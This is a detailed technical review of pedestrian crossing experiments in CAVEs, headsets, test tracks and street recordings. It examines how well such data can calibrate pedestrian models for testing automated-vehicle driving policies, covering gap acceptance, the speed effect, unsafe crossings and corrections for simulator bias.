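The Highly Immersive Kinematic Experimental Research laboratory (HIKER) at the University of Leeds is a CAVE with a floor of 9 by 4 metres. According to *Revisiting Street Crossing Simulators* (Maruhn, 2022), it has the largest walking space of any such pedestrian simulator. *Who goes first?* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the equipment. Eight projectors display the street on the floor and glass walls, refreshing the image 120 times a second. Cameras track the participant's glasses, and the software redraws the scene to match their head position. Fourteen markers on the body let the cameras also record arm, leg and trunk movements. Participants can see their own feet on the virtual road, but the perspective is correct for only one viewer, which makes it hard to study people crossing in groups.

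A head-mounted display shows each eye a separate image of the street and tracks the wearer's head movements. It hides the laboratory and the wearer's body, unless extra sensors allow the software to draw a virtual body. According to Maruhn, a common tracking system covers up to 10 by 10 metres, but many rooms are smaller. Qi and Menozzi (2023), in *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, had 4.1 metres of space for a street 7 metres wide, so they doubled the distance each step covered in the virtual world. They recorded positions five times a second, and a car at 33 km/h moves 1.8 metres between records.

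Sound gets less attention than the picture, and Maruhn lists how realistic it needs to be as an open question. Qi and Menozzi asked their participants what they had based each decision on. Of the 770 factors participants named, 230 were the car's speed, 169 its distance and 59 its sound.

People also tend to underestimate distances in virtual scenes, though less so in newer headsets. Maruhn's experiment on this used targets only 3 to 3.5 metres away, whereas the cars in crossing experiments may start more than 90 metres away. At 95 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide fills about one degree of the view, and the resolution of the display limits how well participants can see it move. If a model with a parameter for visual noise, such as the one by Yueyang Wang and colleagues, is fitted to their behaviour, that parameter will include some of the headset's blur as well as the noise in human vision.

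### A button press and a car that never reacts

Pekkanen and colleagues' accumulation model and Yueyang Wang and colleagues' learned model both rest on one headset experiment, which *At the Zebra Crossing* (Giles, Markkula and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. Twenty people aged 24 to 60 (average age 28) stood at a virtual zebra crossing on a road 5.85 metres wide. A car appeared and began to approach when they turned their heads to the right. They pressed a trigger when they thought it was safe to cross, and the software moved their viewpoint across the road at 1.31 metres per second. They could not speed up, and the car followed its programmed motion whether or not they had pressed.

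Each participant saw 16 approaches once each, in shuffled order. Six of the cars kept a steady 25 or 50 km/h from a starting TTA of 2.29, 4.58 or 6.87 seconds. Eight braked as soon as they appeared and stopped 4 or 8 metres away, decelerating at between 0.55 and 4.05 metres per second squared. The other two slowed to 5 km/h and kept moving. The later models use the 14 decisions each participant made about the steady and stopping cars, 280 in total.

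Crossing times often fell into separate clusters. When a car kept a steady speed and left just enough time to cross, some people crossed early and others waited for it to pass. When a car stopped for them, many crossed early in its approach, and a smaller group waited until it had nearly or completely stopped. When a car slowed without stopping, a third, small cluster let it pass first.

The scripted car approached every participant in exactly the same way, so any difference in timing must have come from the participants. The drawback is that they could not influence the car.

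### A driver and a pedestrian in one scene

Kalantari and colleagues had a person drive the car. They linked HIKER to a driving simulator, a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome on a moving base, and recruited 32 driver-pedestrian pairs. Each pair waited in separate rooms beforehand and never met. The driver saw the pedestrian as a cluster of pink balls, one for each body marker. The pedestrian saw a car with nobody at the wheel, so they could not make eye contact.

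The pedestrian waited behind a virtual bus stop that hid the nearest lane. When the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds away, a tone that only the pedestrian could hear signalled them to step up to the kerb, look, and cross if it felt safe. Half of the encounters were at a zebra crossing, where British pedestrians have priority, and half were at an unmarked spot. The researchers asked both participants to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but still wanted to stay safe. Each pair completed 40 trials, four for each combination of gap and crossing type. One of the 1,280 trials was lost because of a technical fault.

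At the zebra crossing, every pedestrian went first when the gap was 5 seconds or longer. At the unmarked spot, only slightly more than 80% went first even when the gap was 7 seconds. In Kalantari and colleagues' logistic regression, each extra second of gap multiplied the odds of the pedestrian going first by 6.4, and removing the zebra crossing divided them by 160. Removing the crossing therefore had about the same effect as shortening the gap by 2.7 seconds. Scores on personality questionnaires about thrill-seeking and concern for others predicted who went first much less well than the gap did.

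Pedestrians had priority at the zebra, but they set off 0.15 seconds later there than at the unmarked spot and took 0.29 seconds longer to reach the middle of the road. Drivers also lost 0.86 seconds more at the zebra. The researchers suspect that some of these delays occurred because both were in a hurry. A driver who is late slows only a little, the pedestrian hesitates, and the driver may speed up again before giving way.

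No pair collided. In fewer than 1% of the trials (at most a dozen), a pedestrian stepped out so late that the driver had to brake hard or swerve.

Markkula and colleagues tested COMMOTIONS on these encounters. *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* later compared them with recordings from a street in the same city and reports good relative validity.

### What the task does to the decision

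Researchers who work with real cars seldom let participants step in front of them, and often ask for a signal instead. Qi and Menozzi used a headset to compare signalling with walking. Their 24 participants were 19 to 30 years old, nearly all of them students or staff at ETH Zurich, and each met a car with a "self-driving" sign on its roof 16 times. In half of the encounters, participants stepped forward at the first moment they would cross and stepped back at the last moment they would. In the other half, they waited until the last moment they considered acceptable and then really walked. The researchers measured the critical gap, the shortest one a person will accept, as the car's distance at that last moment. Among the 20 people with complete data, the critical gap was more than twice as large when they walked, and they also reported more stress.

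Some of this difference may arise because the two tasks define the moment differently. In the stepping task, people step back just after the last chance to cross has gone, but in the walking task they have to start just before it goes, so the same judgement produces a smaller gap in the stepping task. A half-second difference would amount to 4.6 metres at 33 km/h. The doubled stride probably had the opposite effect, since people who cover ground twice as fast need less time to cross. Participants found neither task very natural, mainly because they had trouble deciding what their last acceptable moment was.

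The trigger in Giles and colleagues' experiment falls between stepping and walking, because pressing it moved the participant across the road. The factor of two therefore doesn't apply to it directly, but models fitted to button presses may well produce pedestrians who cross too boldly. These models can also get the timing wrong, as Pekkanen and colleagues' model did at first with people who walked in a CAVE.

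Seeing a virtual body of their own also affects which gaps people accept. Maruhn had 29 people cross a single lane between virtual cars that drove at a constant 30 km/h, with gaps that grew from 1 to 6 seconds. Participants crossed without a virtual body, with one that copied their movements, and with one that also copied their finger movements. They accepted smaller gaps when they had a body, and tracking their fingers made no difference. Another headset experiment, *Empirically Evaluating the Effects of Eye Height and Self-Avatars*, reports safer and better controlled crossings with a virtual body than without. Both results can be true, because people who time their steps better can safely use a shorter gap. But Maruhn counted many virtual collisions in all three conditions, with no significant difference between them.

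People in a CAVE can always see their own bodies, so a model calibrated there may accept shorter gaps than one calibrated in a headset without a virtual body. Having headset participants press a button instead of walking would probably shift the headset model towards shorter gaps. Experiments that vary only one of these factors at a time cannot establish the net effect.

The effect of time pressure is harder to judge because Kalantari and colleagues gave everybody the same instruction, with no relaxed group for comparison. Even whether it made pedestrians more or less likely to go first is unclear, since it gave the pedestrian a reason to step out and the driver a reason not to yield. A pedestrian model calibrated on these data would represent only people under time pressure.

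Repeating the task also seems to change how people cross. Maruhn's participants accepted smaller gaps in the second and third blocks of trials than in the first. They may have become better at the task or learned that a virtual car cannot hurt them. People do take the threat seriously at first. In a pilot for Qi and Menozzi's experiment, six of seven volunteers called the collisions scary, and four dodged so abruptly that they risked hitting the wall or the experimenter. The researchers then made the car vanish before it could touch anybody, which protected the participants but also removed the penalty for a bad decision.

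Repeated trials can reverse a common finding. Many street studies have found that people accept shorter gaps after a long wait, but pedestrians in Kalantari and colleagues' experiment were less likely to go first the longer they had waited. They waited mostly behind the bus stop between trials, whereas pedestrians on a street watch one gap after another go by and may grow impatient.

Schneider, Ratter and Bengler argue in *Pedestrian Behavior in Virtual Reality* that researchers tend to neglect motivation and attention. Participants who hear a tone and know that a car is coming have good reason to look for it. Such data therefore include few pedestrians who step out without looking, and a driving policy has to handle them too.

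Old people and young children are also missing from these experiments. The pedestrians in Kalantari and colleagues' experiment were between 19 and 34. German accident figures cited by Maruhn show that children, young adults and older people are more likely than others to be in a pedestrian accident. But many headsets do not fit a child's head, and children get sick in simulators more easily than young adults. Qi and Menozzi excluded anyone prone to motion sickness. Maruhn also cites a study in which children aged 5 to 9 said they relied mainly on the car's distance, which is dangerous when the car is fast. Pekkanen and colleagues' model would need a larger weight on distance for such children than the one fitted to adults.

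### Which parameters an experiment can fix

With scripted cars, an experimenter can separate cues that usually go together in traffic. Giles and colleagues combined two speeds with three TTAs, so a modeller can use their data to estimate separate weights for distance and TTA. Two speeds are too few to show whether the effect of speed levels off as cars get faster, as the looming model predicts. Because the software controlled the walking, the button presses also don't show how fast people like to walk or how much they dislike hurrying, and COMMOTIONS needs values for both.

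Kalantari and colleagues' data have nearly the opposite strengths. The markers recorded the pedestrian's every step, and the driver could respond to it. But the drivers all kept to about 30 miles per hour until they met the pedestrian, so a 3-second gap was always about 40 metres and a 7-second gap about 94. Pedestrians who judge gaps by distance would therefore behave almost identically to those who judge by time. The researchers' regression showed no significant effect of the car's speed, but this is weak evidence against the speed effect seen elsewhere, because they had not varied speed on purpose.

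Modelling how a driver and a pedestrian settle who goes first requires data in which both can react. *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues* reports that the car often went first when drivers braked late and softly, and that drivers drifted slightly away from the pedestrian when they were not going to yield and towards the pedestrian when they were. An experiment with a steady, scripted car could not have revealed this. But when both people can react, a driver may brake because the pedestrian has moved, or the reverse. Kalantari and colleagues controlled only the initial gap and the type of crossing, so they can be confident about cause and effect only for those two.

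Kalantari (2023), in *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models*, used the same data to compare five models. Four came from game theory, which treats an encounter as a pair of choices in which each person's payoff depends on what the other does. The models based on behavioural game theory, which draws on how people actually play such games, did better than the conventional game theory models. Kalantari also found that road users varied a lot and recommended analysing them individually.

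In the regression on who went first, stable differences between pairs made up 43% of the variation that the measured factors left unexplained. But each pedestrian met only one driver, so the data can't distinguish a bold pedestrian from one paired with an obliging driver. Changing partners between blocks would have separated the two effects. Giles and colleagues avoid this problem by using scripted cars, but each participant saw each approach only once, so it is hard to tell whether someone was generally cautious or just cautious on that trial.

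Even when the data do bear on a parameter, its fitted value can be unreliable. Giles and colleagues tried three accumulation models on their data. One with two stages fitted best, with a log-likelihood of −872 (higher is better). When they gave each stage its own noise parameter, the log-likelihood dropped to −925. The more flexible model should fit at least as well, because setting its two noise levels equal gives the original model. The search algorithm had settled on a poor solution. Giles and colleagues acknowledge this and call for larger and more varied data sets and for tests on data not used in the fitting.

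### Rare choices in small samples

Dangerous crossings are the most useful to a tester, but these experiments gave people very few chances to make one. In Giles and colleagues' data, each person twice faced a car travelling at a steady speed with a TTA of 2.29 seconds, for 40 decisions in total. If people accepted such a gap once in a hundred times, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no crossings in those 40 decisions. Kalantari and colleagues' shortest gap at the unmarked spot came up 128 times, and at the same acceptance rate, the chance of seeing no crossings would still be 28%.

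The problem is worse for individuals. Someone who makes a reckless choice in one crossing out of a hundred has an 87% chance of completing 14 trials without making one, in which case the data can't distinguish them from someone who never would.

A fitted model still produces a number for these cases, but the number comes from the shape of its curve. Suppose that in one pair the pedestrian goes first 80% of the time with a 7-second gap and no zebra. Kalantari and colleagues' regression then implies 38% at 6 seconds, 9% at 5 seconds and 0.24% at 3 seconds. At 0.24%, 128 trials would produce 0.3 crossings on average, so the experiment could not have distinguished that rate from one a tenth or twice as large. Another curve could fit the longer gaps equally well and give a very different rate at 3 seconds. A developer who runs a million simulated encounters will see many of these crossings, but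 nobody has measured how often people make them.

More trials per person would help if everyone is occasionally reckless. But participants also become practised and bored, and sickness gets worse with time in the simulator. Giles and colleagues stopped at 16 trials to keep behaviour natural. Stronger time pressure would produce more risky crossings, which is useful for studying how they unfold, but their frequency would then be a poor guide to how often they happen on ordinary streets.

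If the risk comes from a few reckless people, running more trials with the same participants doesn't help. If 1% of the population would take almost any gap in traffic, a sample of 32 pedestrians has a 72% chance of including none of them, however often each participant crosses. Researchers would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of including at least one.

Cheaper equipment could make such numbers possible. Maruhn had 30 people do a crossing experiment at home, using their own smartphones in a cardboard viewer, and 30 others do the same in a laboratory. The comparison established neither a difference nor equivalence between the groups. Because the viewers were uncomfortable, Maruhn limited the experiment to ten trials per person. The phones also could not track people's steps, so the experiment went back to having participants press a button.

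## The same crossing task in virtual and real surroundings

Models fitted to laboratory data describe pedestrians on a street only if people behave similarly in both places. Researchers can check this by giving people the same crossing task with virtual cars and with real ones. Few have done so, because real cars are hard to keep on schedule and volunteers cannot safely walk out in front of them. People were bolder among virtual cars in some of these comparisons and more careful in others.

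### A test track, a CAVE and a headset

The most detailed comparison comes from *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021). The real setting was a single lane, 4.8 metres wide, in a university car park in Garching, Germany. Two cars approached from the right at a steady 30 or 50 km/h, with 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds between them. Participants stood at the edge of the lane and stepped forward when they would have started to cross between the cars. The step triggered a light barrier, and participants did not go on to cross.

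The researchers then built a virtual copy of the car park and ran the same task in Versailles, using a CAVE and a headset. The CAVE was a corridor of screens without stereoscopic depth or an image on the floor. The headset showed depth and gave participants a virtual body. Each of the three settings had its own 30 participants, half men and half women, aged 20 to 35. Each participant saw every combination of speed and gap twice, making 20 decisions per person and 600 per setting.

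People accepted 47.5% of the gaps on the track, 45.0% in the CAVE and 36.0% in the headset. The percentages by gap, averaged over the two speeds, look like this:

| Gap | Test track | CAVE | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 s | 7% | 14% | 2% |
| 3 s | 47% | 44% | 23% |
| 4 s | 85% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 s | 99% | 93% | 93% |

The CAVE average is close to the track average because two errors cancel. People in the CAVE accepted about twice as many 2-second gaps as people on the track, but rejected more of the long ones. People using the headset were more reluctant to cross at every gap length where a difference was possible.

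### Matching the average and missing the danger

Because nobody crossed, Schneider and colleagues had to calculate the post-encroachment time (PET). They took the length of the gap and subtracted both the crossing initiation time, measured from the moment the first car had passed, and the time each person would have needed to walk clear of the middle of the lane, based on a walking speed measured beforehand. Suppose somebody needs 2.2 seconds to walk clear and accepts a 2-second gap. If they start 0.3 seconds before the first car has fully passed, their PET is 2 + 0.3 − 2.2, or 0.1 seconds, and they just get across. If they start 0.2 seconds after it has passed, their PET is −0.4 seconds, so the second car would hit them.

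By this calculation, 3.8% of the accepted crossings on the track would have been unsafe, against 11.5% in the CAVE and 2.8% in the headset. The CAVE's average acceptance rate was closer to the track's, differing by 2.5 percentage points compared with 11.5 for the headset, but its share of unsafe crossings was three times as high as the track's. A researcher who validated both simulators by their overall acceptance rates would therefore pick the CAVE, and a pedestrian model calibrated there would make unsafe crossings far too often.

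These percentages are based on 11 unsafe decisions on the track, 31 in the CAVE and 6 in the headset. If every decision were independent, the true rate of unsafe decisions in the CAVE could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5.8 times the rate on the track, and the rate in the headset could be between about a quarter of the track rate and twice that rate. The real uncertainty is larger, because each person made 20 decisions and a few reckless people could account for many of the 31 unsafe ones in the CAVE.

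Short gaps explain only part of the excess in unsafe decisions. People in the CAVE accepted 19 gaps of 1 or 2 seconds, so at least 12 of their 31 unsafe decisions involved gaps of 3 seconds or more. A person who starts promptly can usually cross in a gap that long, but people in the simulators started late. On the track, most people stepped forward before the first car had completely passed. At a 3-second gap, people in the CAVE started later than people on the track, by 0.44 seconds at 30 km/h and 0.51 seconds at 50 km/h. People wearing the headset started about 0.4 seconds later at both speeds.

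People started crossing later when the gap was longer, but only in the CAVE. Schneider and colleagues link this to the lack of a floor projection. A car directly in front of the participant disappeared from view, so it made sense to wait until it reappeared on the other side. The HIKER laboratory in Leeds projects onto the floor, so a model calibrated there may not have this fault.

The unsafe counts are also based on everyone walking at their usual average speed, but several participants said they would normally hurry when the gap was small. Ignoring this probably inflates the counts in all three settings, though not necessarily by the same amount.

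The test track also differs from a real street. People there could see that they would not have to walk in front of the car, and they said they would take greater risks in real traffic. People in the simulators tended to say they would be more careful in real traffic. Headset users already accepted fewer gaps than people on the track, so if taking greater risks means accepting more gaps and being more careful means accepting fewer, both predictions cannot be true of the same street. People's opinions of how realistically they behaved are therefore a poor substitute for measuring it.

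### Whether speed matters outside the simulator

Several of the models described earlier were credited with reproducing the speed effect, in which people cross more readily in front of a faster car at the same time to arrival (TTA). Schneider and colleagues found the effect in both simulators. When the speed rose from 30 to 50 km/h, acceptance rose from 41% to 49% in the CAVE and from about 33% to 39% in the headset. On the track it went from 47% to 48%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that people are more sensitive to speed in simulators.

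A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. To find out, one has to test the difference itself. In Schneider and colleagues' regression, the coefficient for speed was 2.04 on the track, with a standard error of 1.25, and 3.04 in the CAVE, with a standard error of 1.30. The difference divided by its standard error is

(3.04 − 2.04) / √(1.25² + 1.30²) = 0.55

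A value beyond about 2 would count as significant. The same calculation for the headset gives 0.53. The raw percentages are a little stronger evidence of a difference, since the effect in the CAVE is about 7 points larger than on the track, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points if the decisions are independent. The confidence interval for the track coefficient runs from −0.35 to 4.61, so it includes zero and both simulator values. Speed also delayed when people stepped forward in all three settings, so it did affect people on the track.

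*Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments* (Feldstein and Dyszak, 2020) gives better evidence for a difference. The same 30 people faced an approaching car on a real road and in a headset, and stepped back when they felt it was no longer safe to cross. Their decisions on the real road depended on how long the car would take to arrive, but in the headset they seemed to depend on how far away it was, regardless of its speed.

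Deciding by distance produces the speed effect because a faster car covers the same distance in less time. Someone who always steps back when the car is 18 metres away has a margin of 2.2 seconds at 30 km/h but only 1.6 seconds at 40 km/h. Feldstein and Dyszak's result is more convincing than the difference between Schneider and colleagues' groups, because each person served as their own comparison. However, Feldstein and Dyszak's cars drove at between 30 and 40 km/h, a narrow range in which a modest effect of speed on the real road would be hard to detect.

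However, in the video recordings and field tests that Tian and colleagues cite, people did cross more readily in front of faster vehicles. One weakness of recordings is that nobody assigns the speeds. A slow car may be about to turn or give way, which would encourage people to cross and hide the speed effect. Fast cars may be more common on busy roads where people have become impatient, which would exaggerate it. *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality* falls between virtual and real surroundings because it used filmed traffic. Its 55 participants watched 360-degree videos in a headset and less often intended to cross when the vehicle was slower. The effect therefore doesn't depend on computer graphics, but it could still depend on the headset.

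Together, these results suggest that the speed effect exists on real roads and that simulators may exaggerate it, though nobody has established by how much. Schneider and colleagues propose that the display's limits could explain the exaggeration. If a display lets people judge a car's movement only within the last 100 metres, they can watch it for 12 seconds at 30 km/h but only 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h. With less time to watch, they may rely on distance instead.

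Matching the speed effect seen in a simulator is therefore evidence that a pedestrian model acts like the volunteers, but much weaker evidence that it acts like people on a real street. The large weight on distance in Pekkanen and colleagues' accumulation model, for example, may partly reflect what their participants could see in a headset.

The error could affect a comparison of driving policies. Suppose one policy approaches a crossing at 50 km/h and another at 30 km/h, and a pedestrian has to decide whether to cross when the vehicle is 4 seconds away. In Schneider and colleagues' study, 73% of people in the headset accepted this gap at the higher speed and 52% at the lower one. On the track, 85% accepted it at both speeds. A developer using a model fitted to the headset data would conclude that the slower approach keeps many people waiting at the kerb, when it may keep few waiting.

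### Other comparisons, other directions

Feldstein and Dyszak's participants were bolder in the headset than on the road. According to Schneider and colleagues, they stepped back when the car was on average about 2 seconds away in the headset and 2.8 seconds away on the real road. Maruhn's article on the cardboard viewers, *VR Pedestrian Simulator Studies at Home* (2021), points out that in the same experiment, whether the car was light or dark influenced people in the same way in both settings. The headset therefore had relative validity for the colour of the car but not for its speed, even with the same people doing the same task.

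Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety*, also put people in matching real and virtual scenes. They found no statistically significant difference in intention to cross, estimated distance or perceived risk, but estimates of speed did differ. They consider virtual reality usable at vehicle speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h). An earlier conference paper by the same group, *The Reality of Virtual Reality*, likewise reports no difference on most tasks. Schneider and colleagues read that paper as evidence that people are more cautious in virtual reality, because a smaller share intended to cross in the virtual scene. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a drop in the sample can be too small to rule out chance. Schneider and colleagues also report that people in the virtual scene perceived the vehicle as faster, which would make them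 more careful.

The closest match comes from Angulo and colleagues (2023). *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool for understanding and evaluating* compared pedestrians crossing a real street between junctions with people who walked across a replica of it in a headset. The median accepted gap was 8.05 seconds on the street and 8.20 seconds in the headset. Average walking speed was 3.32 mph on the street and 3.52 mph in the headset. Neither difference was significant.

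This is encouraging for ordinary crossings, and unlike on the test track, people on the street actually walked in front of traffic. But at 3.32 mph a person covers nearly 12 metres in 8.05 seconds, enough to cross about three traffic lanes, so a typical crossing left plenty of time. Behaviour in the two settings can match at gaps this long and still differ at 3 seconds, where misjudging the car would matter. *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity*, a review by Spitzer and Graham (2025), adds that people in this experiment waited longer before crossing in virtual reality.

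Angulo's 2021 thesis on the same kind of simulator, *Pedestrian Safety*, reports that 86% of participants found the virtual crossing consistent with their real experience. In *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2023), 62 people tried a virtual crossing system, and 290 others compared paths that people had walked in virtual reality with real ones. Such ratings can expose unnatural movement, but they can't reveal a half-second bias in when people decide to go, because a path that starts half a second too late looks the same on a map.

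All of these cars either kept going or could have, but an automated vehicle will often brake for the pedestrian. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Alcalá in Spain, covers this case. The researchers rebuilt a campus crosswalk in the CARLA simulator and had 18 people, aged 24 to 62, cross in front of an automated car at both the real and virtual crosswalks. The car approached at 30 km/h and always stopped in the main trials, braking at either 0.9 or 1.8 metres per second squared. In half of those trials, a light on its front changed from red to green to show that it had detected the pedestrian.

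With the light off, people in virtual reality let the car get closer before deciding to cross than people did on the real crosswalk. The car was slowing down to let them pass, so a shorter distance meant that they had waited longer to see whether it would stop, whereas in a gap-acceptance task it would count as boldness. In virtual reality, they also felt less safe and spent more time looking at the car while crossing. With the light on, the differences in distance and waiting time were not clear.

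Martín Serrano and colleagues combined four measures of caution and report 99.7% to 99.9% certainty that people were more careful in virtual reality when the light was off. This overstates the evidence because their method assumes that the measures are independent, but when a car follows a fixed braking programme, someone who waits longer will necessarily find it closer. Still, the difference in distance was clear on its own, with a probability below 1% of arising by chance for either kind of braking.

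The light also had more influence in the virtual version. On the real crosswalk, people set off with the car further away when it braked gently without a light than when it braked hard with one. In virtual reality, they said they felt safer with hard braking and a light than with gentle braking and no light. The researchers suspect the virtual light was easier to see than the real one. A developer choosing between earlier braking and a brighter signal might therefore draw the wrong conclusion from the virtual experiment.

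Virtual surroundings also affect how people walk. In *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 179 people of various ages as they walked normally, walked fast and ran. Each person did this in a real setting, a spacious virtual setting and a narrow virtual setting. Walking speed, stride length and path straightness differed between real and virtual surroundings, but limb angles did not. In the spacious virtual setting, people kept to a straight line for about the first 2.8 metres, then strayed more the older they were and the faster they moved. The narrow virtual setting distorted their movement considerably.

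Zou and colleagues recommend limiting virtual walks to about 2.8 metres, which is little more than half the width of the lane in Garching. Their experiment measured movement rather than gap choice, so it can't be used to judge whether people accept too many gaps or too few. But PET depends on walking speed as well as gap choice. At 1.4 metres per second, a person crosses a 4.8-metre lane in 3.4 seconds. If virtual surroundings slow them by 10%, they need 3.8 seconds, and a model that copies their speed has 0.4 seconds less safety margin on every crossing.

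### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the different tasks people were given. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality are reluctant to commit to either accepting or rejecting a gap. When the task is to step forward, this reluctance makes them seem cautious, because they start late or not at all. When the task is to step back, it makes them seem bold, because they stay in place while the car gets closer. This explanation also fits the crosswalk in Alcalá, where people hesitated while the car was braking and so set off when it was closer.

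A single delay could therefore explain results that look like opposites. The delay of about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds that Schneider and colleagues measured is roughly the right size, but probably too small to account for the whole difference of about 0.8 seconds in Feldstein and Dyszak's experiment. A constant delay also can't explain why people in their headset based their decisions on distance, because it would take the same number of seconds off the margin at every speed, leaving the decisions tied to time. Researchers could measure the delay separately by asking people in each setting to step when a lamp lights up, which requires no judgement about traffic.

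People may accept similar gaps in virtual and real surroundings partly because errors in how they see the virtual car cancel out. If a display makes a car look nearer than it is, people will be more careful, and if it makes the car look slower, they will be bolder. These effects cancel when distance and speed both look smaller by the same proportion. A car 40 metres away at 10 metres per second needs 4 seconds to arrive, and so does one that appears to be 32 metres away at 8 metres per second. Schneider and colleagues warn that people in virtual reality might accept a gap for this reason, while people on a track accept it because they judged speed and distance correctly. Such a match could disappear with another headset or at another speed.

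A virtual car cannot hurt anybody, which would explain the bold choices people made in Feldstein and Dyszak's headset and the short gaps they accepted in the CAVE. It cannot explain the results from Alcalá, where people were more careful with the virtual car than with the real one. The real car had a backup driver and a supervisor with an emergency stop, and it braked conservatively, so participants may have found little to fear. Most of them also had little or no experience with virtual reality, and the picture refreshed only 15 to 20 times a second. At 15 times a second, a car doing 30 km/h moves more than half a metre between images, which makes it harder to see that it has begun to brake.

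The participants also differed. Schneider and colleagues tested young adults in Germany on the track and others in France in the simulators, so national habits could have caused some of the difference in results. A small follow-up makes this less likely. *Cross-Platform Validation of Pedestrian Simulators*, the final report of the project behind the experiment, describes a test in which 13 people stood on the real track and saw virtual cars laid over a live video of their surroundings. Like the headset users in France, they accepted fewer gaps than the people who faced real cars. This suggests that the difference came from the display or the virtual cars rather than the country, although 13 people is a small sample.

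### Correcting a simulator

If simulators distort behaviour in a consistent way, researchers could measure the distortion once and correct their models for it. Schneider and colleagues' headset data look promising for this. Acceptance rates in the headset were 2%, 23%, 63% and 93% for gaps of 2 to 5 seconds. Multiplying the odds of acceptance by 3.2 changes these to 5%, 49%, 84% and 98%, close to the track figures of 7%, 47%, 85% and 99%.

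The fit is less impressive than it looks because the factor was chosen after seeing the track data. It also works less well when the speeds are separated. At a 4-second gap, it gives 77% acceptance at 30 km/h and 90% at 50 km/h, while the track had 85% at both. It fails in the CAVE, where it would raise acceptance of 2-second gaps from 14% to 35%, because the correction needed there would lower acceptance of short gaps and raise acceptance of long ones.

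Even with the same equipment, a correction that works for one task may not work for another. The project report also describes an earlier experiment in which 90 people, including a group of twelve-year-olds, walked across a virtual two-lane road with cars at 40 or 60 km/h. They accepted more gaps, started earlier and had more collisions in the headset than in the CAVE. In the stepping experiment, people had accepted fewer gaps in the headset than in the CAVE. Because the order reversed, the correction for at least one of the two displays must have changed, whatever people would do on a real road. The experiments also differed in age groups, road width and speeds, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

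A correction based on Feldstein and Dyszak would make simulated pedestrians more careful, while one based on Schneider and colleagues' headset results would make them bolder. A researcher who applied either to the button presses behind Pekkanen and colleagues' model would be guessing at both the direction and the size of the correction needed.

Correcting the model's parameters instead of its output might be more durable. Yueyang Wang and colleagues' learned model has separate parameters for visual noise and for the dislike of looming. Researchers could fit it to the same people's decisions on a track and in a headset and see which parameters change. If only the visual noise changed, they could replace the headset value with one for normal eyesight and keep the rest. They would then need to test whether the corrected model predicts decisions made in front of real cars, using decisions that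 were not part of the fitting. If the dislike of looming changed too, people would be weighing the risk differently, and a better display would not solve the problem.

Any correction will be least reliable for the choices that lead to collisions. Unsafe choices were between 1.5 and 5.8 times as common in the CAVE as on the track, so a developer who counted 100 collisions caused by such choices could expect anywhere from 17 to 67 from people who behave as they did on the track.

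## Recordings of ordinary traffic

Cameras above an ordinary crossing record pedestrians on real trips and drivers who can respond to them, whereas volunteers on a test track know they are in an experiment. Researchers in Leeds have used such recordings to check a pedestrian simulator. Other researchers train simulated road users directly on large collections of recorded traffic, without using a pedestrian simulator.

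### Two crossings in Leeds

In Kalantari and colleagues' distributed simulator, 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians met in pairs. *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* (2025), by Kalantari, Lin and colleagues, compared those encounters with traffic at two marked crossings in the same city. One was an ordinary zebra crossing over two lanes. The other was a staggered crossing, where pedestrians cross one lane to an island and then cross the second lane a little further along. The staggered crossing is the closer match because pedestrians in the simulator also crossed a single lane.

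Stereo cameras on lamp posts tracked road users for seven days at each site in May 2022. *Trajectories of interacting drivers and pedestrians* (Markkula, 2024) presents the recordings as a data set. An algorithm searched them for cases in which a pedestrian and a car on the near lane entered the crossing area within 7 seconds of each other. It found 813, which the researchers checked on video. They removed 251: 131 in which the car went first and the pedestrian had not turned towards the crossing before the car arrived, 62 with groups of three or more pedestrians, 26 in which the sensors had misclassified a bus or lorry as a car, 20 in which a bus or lorry stood between the pedestrian and the car, and 12 with no pedestrian. This left 562 encounters, 243 at the ordinary zebra crossing and 319 at the staggered one.

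The largest exclusion raises the study's main figure, the share of encounters in which pedestrians went first. According to the tables in Kalantari's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the study, that share was 76% (429 of 562 encounters). The car went first in all 131 cases without a visible reaction, so including them would lower the share to 62%. Leaving them out makes sense if those people were not yet trying to cross. But someone looking at a phone might also fail to turn towards the crossing, and a driving policy has to handle such pedestrians too.

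### Where street and simulator agree

In both settings, more pedestrians went first when the car was further away in time, and drivers lost less time. Other measures differed:

| Measure | Simulator | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Average time drivers lost by letting a pedestrian go first | 4.49 s | 2.56 s |
| Car speed at the start of the encounter | Mostly 12–15 m/s | Mostly 0–12 m/s |
| Walking speed | Slower | Faster |
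| Effect of age on walking speed | None found (ages 19–34) | Older people slower |

The researchers suggest that drivers lost more time in the simulator because the instruction to hurry made both participants compete. The cars' speeds may also explain much of the difference. In the thesis's regression for the street, drivers lost another 0.22 seconds for each extra metre per second of initial speed. The midpoints of the speed ranges are 6 metres per second on the street and 13.5 in the simulator, which would account for about 1.7 of the 1.9 seconds. This estimate is rough because it extends the street regression to speeds that were rare on the street.

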